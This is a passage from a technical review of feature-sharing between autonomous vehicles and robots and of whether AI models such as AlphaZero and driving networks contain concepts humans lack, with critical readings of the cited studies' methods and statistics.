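| DAIR-V2X | HEAL | Lu and colleagues | 0.392 | 0.770 |

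STAMP clearly helped in its developers' tests, but in the retest by Shao and colleagues it did worse than no sharing. Both cars and the protocol network used lidar in their V2V4Real test, so a mismatch between cameras and lidar can't explain that result. The choice of encoders or training details may have mattered. A third team found STAMP competitive on DAIR-V2X. These methods therefore seem sensitive to the set-up, and each team's comparison favours its own method.

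Sharing finished detections also worked poorly on the real recordings. It gave an AP50 of 0.471 on V2V4Real in the tests by Gao and colleagues, and 0.376 on DAIR-V2X in the HEAL row's test, slightly below the scores without sharing.

*Pragmatic Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception via Generative Communication Mechanism* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes the third team's system, GenComm, which generates features instead of translating them. The sender transmits a small map of where things are. The receiver starts from noise and uses this map to guide the generation of a full feature map in its own code. This reduced the amount of data by a factor of up to 64. The table shows the training needed to add new models and the AP50 on V2X-Real, another set of real recordings.

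| Method | Trained parameters | AP50, two partners | AP50, four partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL's alignment | 31.18 million | 0.582 | 0.590 |
| STAMP | 1.64 million | 0.588 | 0.588 |
| GenComm | 0.31 million | 0.618 | 0.636 |

All the networks in this test used the same type of lidar encoder and differed mainly in depth, so they were probably more alike than competing makers' networks would be. GenComm also needs a separate message extractor for each direction between two models. If one maker has two models and another has three, they need 12 extractors. Because the receiver fills in most of the features itself, the message may contain little beyond the objects' locations, which would make GenComm more like sharing detections.

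Newer methods try to remove other obstacles. *STAMP* trains its adapters on scenes that both networks have processed. *Linking Modality Isolation in Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception* (2026) points out that makers usually record in different places at different times, and proposes an alignment that needs no shared scenes. In *You Share Beliefs, I Adapt* (Si, Javanmardi and Tsukada, 2025), a simulated car adapts to an unfamiliar partner while in use, without joint training. *GT-Space* (2026) builds the common space from the true positions of objects instead of from any car's network. With *INTACT* (2026), a car sends its partner specific queries about places on the map, so the partner doesn't have to send a compatible map. According to *HeteroPROMPT* (2026), retraining requires access to the newcomer's model, while adapters protect that model but can add delay.

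### Sharing a forecast

A map of the current scene shows where a pedestrian is, but not whether she is about to step into the road. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a system that sends features covering several recent frames, which helps the receiver predict where road users will go.

*V2X-WAM* (You, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of sharing with a world model. A roadside unit and a car run the same encoders on their camera images and last four lidar frames. The unit compresses its features to 12 channels on a 64-by-64 grid, with one byte per value, and sends 49,200 bytes twice a second. The car combines these features with its own and proposes a path. Its world model then predicts how the surrounding traffic will move if the car takes that path, and the planner uses the prediction to correct the path.

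In recordings of 95 real traffic scenes, V2X-WAM's planned path was on average 0.97 metres from the driver's, compared with 1.49 metres for the best earlier cooperative system and 1.69 metres for the best system without cooperation. V2X-WAM also sent about 830 times less data than V2VNet, but only 8 to 9 times less than the two most recent systems in the comparison. Its average collision rate was 0.01%, against 0.12% for the best earlier system, but this difference probably comes from a handful of cases. These tests compare plans with recordings, and You and colleagues leave it to future work to test a car that actually follows its plan.

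The roadside unit in V2X-WAM doesn't send a forecast. It only gives the car's world model a better view to predict from. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), agents do exchange forecasts. Each agent uses its own policy and world model to make a rollout, and the message is based on the predicted latent states:

τ = (zₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₂, …, zₜ₊ₕ)

Most related work comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn to cooperate, usually in simulation. In *Dreamer-CPC* (2026), each agent keeps its own world model and updates it with the others' messages. *MA-JEPA* (2026) uses a joint world model only during training, and afterwards each agent relies on its own. *Dreaming Of Others* (2026) criticises earlier systems for often assuming that agents can access each other's latent states, which avoids the problem that each agent sees only part of the scene.

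Robots can also reach compatible forecasts without exchanging them. In *One Future, Every Robot*, Gazzaev, Gavrilov and Muravyov (2026) trained each robot in a team to predict the same latent representation of the whole team's future from its own history and its neighbours' messages. The training didn't reward agreement between robots, but their predictions agreed more closely than those of a comparison model trained to reconstruct the raw future. Their error in predicting the team's state was also 28.4% lower in familiar conditions, and 64.4% to 75.6% lower when the team's size or network of connections changed. The robots had a common training target, so this doesn't show that separately developed robots would agree.

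### One robot acts on what another sees

*Latent Telepathy* (Wang, Zheng and Wu, 2026) tested whether a robot can learn to use another robot's latent state without being told what it means. In a simulated arena, a barrier had two corridors, one with a hazard. A stationary scout robot could see which corridor had the hazard, but the navigator robot could not. Both used the same frozen encoder. The scout sent its 64-number latent state and two numbers for its relative position, and the navigator learned from reward alone to choose a corridor.

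| Message | Safe corridor chosen |
|---|---|
| Latent state | 99.7% |
| The correct answer, as one bit | 98.8% |
| Camera image | 81.9% |
| Scout's planned path | 47.7% |
| Scout's position | 48.4% |
| Nothing | 49.6% |

The camera image contains everything the latent state does, but one of three training runs with images never rose above chance. The scout's position and path could not have helped, because the scout never moved. Sending a predicted latent state worked as well as sending the current one (99.5%), but the hazard didn't move either, so the test provides little evidence about the value of sharing forecasts.

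A robot can also fail to use a correct message. In an earlier version, the navigator had to discover the other corridor through small random changes to its speed commands, and it failed even when the message was the correct answer. To reach that corridor, it had to average 0.833 of its maximum sideways speed over about 30 steps. Its random commands had a standard deviation of 0.601, so their 30-step average had a standard deviation of 0.601/√30, or about 0.11. The required average was 7.6 standard deviations from zero, so the navigator practically never tried it. Learning succeeded when the navigator instead chose a corridor once per episode and a separate controller drove the robot there.

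The evidence from hardware is limited. An encoder retrained for a physical robot's camera preserved whether the hazard was present in all 102 decisions, but a simple rule that counted red pixels was just as accurate, and the robot did not drive. The task also depends on only one bit of information, which the scout could have sent in a form that people can read.

### Messages that people cannot read

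An engineer investigating a crash can directly check a message that reports a pedestrian at 46 metres, but would first have to decode a list of activations. Wang and colleagues consider messages opaque when agents learn them together with their task, and see a frozen encoder as an improvement because its code doesn't change with the task. But people still need a probe to read that code. When Wang and colleagues applied a hazard probe trained in simulation to real camera images, its accuracy was no better than chance until they refitted it on real data. A probe used to monitor messages could fail in the same way.

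Errors in latent messages can also be hard to notice. When Wang and colleagues replaced the scout's message with a genuine one from a different arena, the navigator chose correctly only 49.2% of the time. Nothing in such a message shows that it describes the wrong place. In the street, a faulty or malicious message could show empty road behind the van. The first car can't check this with its own sensors, because the message is most useful where they can't see. *CoDS* (2025) notes that forced conversion between networks can lose information, which adds another source of error.

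*Among Us* (2023) introduced a defence in which a car looks for consensus among the messages it receives and ignores any that don't fit. This requires enough vehicles to see the same area, so it doesn't help if only one other car can see behind the van. V2X-WAM learns how much weight to give the roadside features at each place and time, and is trained with the message sometimes removed. This prepares it for poor or missing messages, but not necessarily for deliberately misleading ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that cars communicate only within selected groups, which would keep a weak partner from reducing the others' performance. They also cite a finding that attacks were almost ineffective when the attacker didn't know the other cars' models, which is a reason for makers to keep their models private. A digital signature can show who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way,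 but not that the sender's network produced correct output.

### What the standards cover

Industry standards are further along for radio links and detections than for features. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) lists specifications from 3GPP, which sets mobile phone standards, that let vehicles communicate directly or through the mobile network. It also lists a 2023 specification from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, for a message in which vehicles share the objects they have detected. Sharing detected objects is late fusion. People can read its messages, and it needs the least bandwidth of the options, but it is also the one that did not improve detection in the two tests on real recordings.

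A standard for features would have to specify more than a message format, because each encoder represents data in its own way. Makers would have to agree on a common feature space and check their adapters whenever they retrained an encoder. Zhou and colleagues consider agreement on a single protocol space unrealistic because there are so many makers and models. GenComm doesn't need one, but each pair of makers still has to agree to train the message extractors. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that commercial competition and the risk of malicious attacks could prevent such agreements.

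## Do these models contain concepts that humans lack?

People may be unable to read a latent message between two robots even when it describes something ordinary, such as a hazard in a corridor. A non-human concept is more unusual, because it is a feature that a network uses reliably but that no human concept, or simple combination of them, captures.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) uses a broader term, "machine concept", for any property that some function of the machine defines. Its examples include whether a language model refuses to answer and whether the model's unit number 1383 is active. People easily understand what a refusal is, so a machine concept can also be a human one.

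### What an unfamiliar feature could be

Engineers may find a feature in a driving network that is active in certain street scenes but be unable to tell what those scenes have in common. The feature may respond to a pattern that people could learn but have never named. For example, a stopped van's front wheels may turn while its body rises slightly on its springs just before it pulls out. Some drivers probably already react to such signs without having a word for them.

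The feature may also track a quantity that people can't sense directly but that engineers have a name and units for. For example, a lidar sensor records how strongly each surface reflects its laser, and many robot arms measure the torque (turning force) at each joint.

A model may also encode a familiar quantity in an unfamiliar way. V-JEPA 2 spreads a ball's direction over many units, so someone studying one unit at a time might not realise that the group encodes something as ordinary as "moving left".

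A feature can also be a spurious cue, which works in the training data but fails elsewhere. For example, the planner GTRS bases its score for obeying traffic lights partly on whether a car is close ahead. People can understand this cue and recognize that it is unreliable.

Finally, the feature may be an artefact of the method. For example, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn a direction that the network doesn't use.

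### Four tests

Researchers can test whether the network uses a feature by editing that feature and comparing the effect with that of random edits of the same size. They can also check whether the feature is stable by retraining both the SAE and the network from new random starts and seeing whether it returns. A feature that appears in only one training run is more likely to be an accident of training than a concept about traffic.

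Researchers can test whether a feature is new by trying to predict its activation from known concepts. The result depends on which concepts they include. Suppose the activation equals the distance to a van divided by the speed at which the car approaches it. A van 40 metres away, approached at 10 metres per second, gives 4, and so does a van 20 metres away, approached at 5 metres per second. No weighted sum of distance and speed can reproduce this feature exactly, so it might look new. If the researchers add "time to collision" to their list of concepts, the prediction becomes perfect. A failed prediction therefore shows only that the concepts and type of formula they tried don't capture the feature.

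The last test is whether people can learn the concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* suggests asking people to predict the concept's value for new examples and comparing their answers with the machine's. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets a higher standard, "ultra-strong" learning, which requires the machine to communicate what it has learned in a form that measurably improves people's performance.

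The table gives the results we would expect for each explanation.

| What the feature is | Network uses it | Returns after retraining | Reduces to known concepts | People can learn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern without a name | Yes | Probably | No | Probably |
| Quantity from another sense | Yes | Probably, with the same sensor | Yes | Yes, with instruments |
| Familiar quantity in an unfamiliar code | Yes, as a group of units | Probably, perhaps in other units | Yes | They already know it |
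| Spurious cue | Yes | Often, with the same data | Usually | Yes, but it fails in new conditions |
| Artefact of the method | No | Rarely | No | No |

If people fail to learn the feature, it could be noise or it could be too complex for them to grasp. If they do learn it, they lacked the concept only until someone taught it to them.

### What AlphaZero shares with human players

The strongest evidence for a concept that people lacked comes from chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself. Its network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses these outputs to explore how the game could continue.

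Much of what AlphaZero learned about chess is familiar to humans. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues probed its network and could accurately read many human chess concepts from it, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game and its training did not reward human-like play. Many of these concepts became readable around the time its knowledge of openings was developing rapidly.

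AlphaZero also plays moves that surprise experts, as did its predecessor AlphaGo, most famously with its 37th move in a game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues from such cases that systems trained on reward can create new knowledge, because their training favours whatever works, even if no human has tried it. But an original move doesn't prove that the network has an original concept. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) point out that superhuman play could come from sheer computing power, from new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, or from knowledge that people don't have. They count the last two as "superhuman knowledge", which is a looser standard than requiring a concept that can't be reduced to human ones.

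### How to find a concept without a name

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction in the network's activations. They looked for directions that explain why AlphaZero prefers one plan to another:

1. They took two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points, a measure of playing strength, and selected positions in which the two preferred different moves. This favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.
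2. For each position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero's search chose and several worse ones that it had explored.
3. They recorded the network's activations at every step of each continuation.
4. They searched for a vector, v, that scores the chosen continuation at least as high as the worse ones at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations at step t of the chosen continuation and the worse one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v, and keeping it small tends to leave most entries at zero. If the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

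Suppose a layer has two activations. At the first step they are (3, 2) for the chosen continuation and (2, 2) for the worse one, and at the second step they are (5, 1) and (3, 4). A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula, so we also require the chosen continuation to score at least 1 higher at each step. The vector (1, 0) meets this condition, scoring 3 against 2 and then 5 against 3. The vector (1, −1) does too, but the absolute values of its entries sum to 2 instead of 1, so the method selects (1, 0).

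Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games to decide which layers to search. They passed positions from both through the network and counted the independent directions that the activations occupied. In layer 19, they counted 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In the layer that proposes moves, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The researchers take the surplus as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human games. This evidence is rough, because every direction counts equally, however little it affects play.

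### Two filters

Many of the resulting vectors represented known ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues first checked whether each concept could be taught to a weaker player. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.

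In the published examples, students learned a concept faster from positions that illustrate it than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. But training on the concept positions also improved their play in random positions more than training on random positions did. So part of the benefit may come from the concept positions being better training material in general.

The second filter measures novelty. It compares how well a vector can be rebuilt from the main directions in human games, uʰ, and in AlphaZero's games, uᵃ:

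novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

The method chooses the weights β and γ to minimize each error. In a layer with three activations, suppose human games change only the first two and AlphaZero's games change only the first and third. For v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), the best reconstruction from human games is (0.6, 0, 0), with an error of 0.8² = 0.64. AlphaZero's directions reconstruct v exactly, so its novelty score is 0.64. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, which left about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

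However, both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's network, so the score shows only whether a pattern is rarer in human games as AlphaZero encodes them. It doesn't show whether people know the pattern. Grandmasters may understand an idea that rarely appears in their games because their opponents prevent it.

### Teaching the grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each received a different set of three or four. They first solved puzzles based on their concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new ones. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

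| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If each concept counts as one result, these gains and losses imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is encouraging but far from conclusive.

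Seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may also have taught the grandmasters something more general than the concepts, namely to look for less natural moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think top players are less susceptible to it because they routinely search for unusual ideas. A control group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped settle the question. The researchers made this comparison for the AI students but not for the grandmasters, and they describe the human study as a proof of concept.

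### Are these concepts really non-human?

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero would first move it further up the board to provoke a pawn advance, then move it back to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn advance weakens the black king's position just enough that White can later give up its queen, worth 9 points, for pieces worth only 6 and still have the better position. In another puzzle based on the same concept, the grandmaster called the first move "useful" but found part of the plan "not natural".

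Provoking a weakness and sacrificing material are old ideas in chess. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero combines such ideas in unusual ways and applies them in positions where people wouldn't think of them. They compared the new vector with vectors for human concepts and found links to controlling space and to recapturing pieces. But they acknowledge that it is hard to see what the puzzles have in common. They also note that describing a concept in words will make it sound like existing ones, and that a new concept may need a new word. So it is unclear whether this concept is a simple combination of known ones.

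The evidence is weaker on the other tests. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues amplified concept vectors to test whether AlphaZero uses them, but only for concepts that people had already labelled. The test therefore doesn't show that the new vectors cause AlphaZero's choices. The new concepts also come from one program, whose code and games DeepMind can't share. Researchers could look for them in Lc0, an open-source reimplementation.

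The method keeps only teachable concepts, so we can't use it to find out whether AlphaZero has any that people can't learn. Even a teachable concept may not spread. According to *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), a machine's strategy spreads only if people can see that it is better, learn it from one another and pass it on. The paper contrasts AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which have changed human intuitions, with AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures at a superhuman level but hasn't yet changed human intuitions.

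Schut and colleagues say the method might work for other systems, but they tried it only on AlphaZero. A robot that plans with TD-MPC2 also compares better and worse rollouts, which could supply the pairs of plans the method needs. Recorded human drives could replace grandmasters' games. An equivalent of the Elo rating would be harder to find, because driving has no single accepted measure of whether a machine's unusual choice is better than a human's.

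### Removing objects from street scenes

*What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a driving model represents a scene as a set of objects or uses features that don't correspond to anything people would recognise. The researchers studied Alpamayo 1, one of NVIDIA's driving models. They took one front-camera image from each of 210 scenes in nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. They then used an image editor to remove one object at a time and fill the gap with plausible background. The resulting dataset, Counter-nuScenes, contains 3,062 edited images.

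For each image, the model generated several possible paths, and the researchers averaged them. The effect of an object is the average distance between the path with it and the path without it:

AD = (1/T) Σ ‖p̄ₜ(edited) − p̄ₜ(original)‖

Here p̄ₜ is the position on the averaged path at time t, and T is the number of positions.

| Removed object | Number | Average change in path |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 m |
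| Truck | 183 | 0.505 m |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 m |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 m |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 m |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.284 m |

Traffic lights had a larger average effect than people or cars, although they take up little of the image. Removing a red light changed the path by 0.758 metres on average, compared with 0.229 metres for a green one. We would expect this from a model that uses the ordinary concept of a red light, because the car may go once the red light is gone, while removing a green light gives it no new reason to stop. However, the researchers could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights.

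Other results look stranger. In one scene, a tennis racket had the largest effect of any object. In others, a pedestrian who had already crossed the road mattered more than one stepping into the car's path, and a traffic light facing away from the camera mattered more than the car directly ahead. Panda and colleagues say such cases seem to be typical, but they don't count them.

### Why the tennis racket is weak evidence

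The dataset contains only one tennis racket, so nobody can check whether the model responds to rackets in general. The label came from an automatic detector, which may have mistaken something else for a racket. The edit may also have changed something besides the object.

The rankings are also unstable. Panda and colleagues ran the model three times with different random seeds, and only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank. Random rankings would give 0.4% in a scene with 15 objects, about the average, so the model's responses aren't pure noise. But only 39.7% of the objects in the top three stayed there, so being first in one scene means little. All three runs used the same trained network and differed only in the random sampling of paths, so they don't test whether a retrained model would respond to the same things.

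The researchers don't report how far the path moves when only the random seed changes, so we can't tell how much of each effect comes from the missing object. They call the effect of umbrellas negligible, yet removing one moved the path by 0.284 metres, not much less than removing a car did. Random variation may therefore account for a large part of both shifts.

Panda and colleagues also report that removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the real one in 49.3% of cases. They take this as a sign that the model uses the scene as a whole instead of tracking the most important object. But removing an object would also help about half the time if it merely shifted the path at random. They argue more convincingly that several objects can give the same signal. If a junction has two red lights and the editor removes one, the car still has to stop for the other.

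The test conditions were also unusual. Panda and colleagues blanked all the cameras except the front one and gave the model a single still image, so it had no information about motion. A model might rely on odd details under these conditions but not in normal driving.

### Objects without names?

Panda and colleagues then compared the network's activations for the original and edited images. In the part that first processes the image, they measured the change at the removed object's position as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two codes. The result was about −10⁻⁷, and they interpret the minus sign as evidence that the edited area is more "self-consistent" than the original. But cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so a negative value can only be a rounding error. The two codes must have been almost identical, which is hard to believe if a bus was removed from the image, so the comparison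 may not have captured the edit.

They also converted activations from the middle of the network into word scores, to see whether a word such as "bus" became less likely once the bus was gone. The scores hardly changed, and "bus" sometimes became more likely. The researchers conclude that the model represents the geometry of the scene and the relations within it, instead of categories of objects. Their test doesn't support this, because the model could represent buses along a direction that doesn't match the word "bus". A linear probe trained on images with and without buses could check for such a direction. If it found one, the model would have a concept that humans also have, encoded in a way that the word scores don't detect.

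The preprint is also unfinished. One sentence gives the effect of buses as "X, Y m" instead of numbers. The study raises the question of whether driving models contain concepts that humans lack, but it doesn't identify a feature that researchers could put through the four tests.

### Features that nobody could label

Sparse autoencoders seem better suited to the search than a system like CW-Net, whose concepts all have human labels from the start.

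Published counts of unlabelled features are rare. In the robot policies that Swann and colleagues studied, 95 of 120 randomly chosen features matched a recognisable event or visual state, and the other 25, about a fifth, did not. For driving, Gagvani and colleagues grouped 161 of their SAE's 384 features into four clusters and labelled the clusters by speed and route. They left out the other 223 because these were too rare, too common or not active together with enough other features, so those 223 don't count as unlabelled.

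Motzkus and Bernhard say it is generally not feasible to assign a clear meaning to every SAE feature in a driving model, partly because the tools for interpreting features are limited. A heatmap of the pixels that contribute to a feature can't easily show that the feature responds to weather, lighting or overall colour. A feature may also respond to the car's speed, which doesn't appear in a single image. People understand all of these properties, even when the tools don't show that a feature responds to them.

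The SAE itself can also create confusing features. It is meant to give each quantity its own feature, as *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* explains, but a larger dictionary doesn't guarantee this. Motzkus and Bernhard trained 12 SAEs on the same planner, GTRS, and measured how strongly each of three quantities (the car's speed, acceleration and driving command) correlated with its best single feature. With one type of SAE, the average correlation was 0.85 with 256 features but 0.76 with 1,024, because the larger SAE tended to spread these quantities over several features. Another type with 256 features reached only 0.62. A feature that holds only part of the car's speed may be impossible to label, even though speed is a familiar human concept.

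Some unlabelled features may be memories of particular recordings and have no general meaning for people to discover. Swann and colleagues classed most of the features they found as memorised, and Motzkus and Bernhard warn that larger SAEs are more likely to learn individual scenes. Other unlabelled features may disappear when researchers retrain the SAE.

An unlabelled feature is therefore only a candidate for a concept that humans lack. Researchers could first check whether the 25 features in the robot policies reappear in a newly trained SAE, then whether removing them changes the robot's behaviour. They could also compare the features with the robot's joint angles and forces, as well as the video. If a feature passed these tests and still matched nothing on the list, it would be worth trying to teach it to people.

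### Would machines and people settle on the same concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, predicts that non-human concepts should be uncommon. It starts from the observation that most details of an object have no effect on things far away. If X is the complete state of a van, down to every bolt, and Y is the traffic 50 metres behind it, a short summary f(X) is usually enough:

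P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | f(X))

The summary might contain the van's position, size and speed. Once we know these, we learn almost nothing more about the traffic from the positions of the van's bolts. According to the hypothesis, a wide range of learning systems will find roughly the same summaries, because the world determines which details matter at a distance, and these summaries are mostly the concepts people use every day. The Platonic representation hypothesis makes the related claim that different networks represent the world in similar ways, but those ways don't have to match human concepts.

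AlphaZero developed human chess concepts without human examples, which supports Wentworth's view. Probes that found positions and motion in networks trained only on video also support it. But a probe finds only what researchers train it to find, so these results show that machines and people share some concepts, but not how many others the machines have.

One objection is that the right summary depends on what an agent needs to know. A driver needs to know where a cardboard box is and whether it will move. A robot with a suction gripper also needs to know whether air leaks through the cardboard, because that determines whether the grip will hold. The summary also depends on the agent's sensors, since a network can't learn from data it never receives. Machines with different bodies and goals should therefore end up with different concepts.

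A defender of the hypothesis can accept this and reply that machines and people choose from the same set of possible concepts. People seldom think about how much air passes through cardboard, but they can measure it and understand why it matters to the robot. If so, different senses and goals would lead machines to concepts that people don't use but could learn.

The chess results fit this reply, because the grandmasters seem to have learned at least some of AlphaZero's concepts. But they don't show whether people could learn a robot's concepts too. In the queen sacrifice, moving one pawn by one square decides whether White is better or losing, so a small detail can matter even far across the board, while on a street such details usually matter less the farther away they are. A chess program may therefore need complicated concepts that have no equivalent in traffic.

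How a model is trained may also affect whether it learns concepts that humans lack. AlphaZero could develop any concept that helped it win. A policy that imitates human drivers is trained to reproduce decisions that people made using human concepts, so new concepts would help it less, although it can still learn spurious cues. If this argument is right, robots and cars that learn from reward are more likely to have non-human concepts than those that learn from demonstrations.
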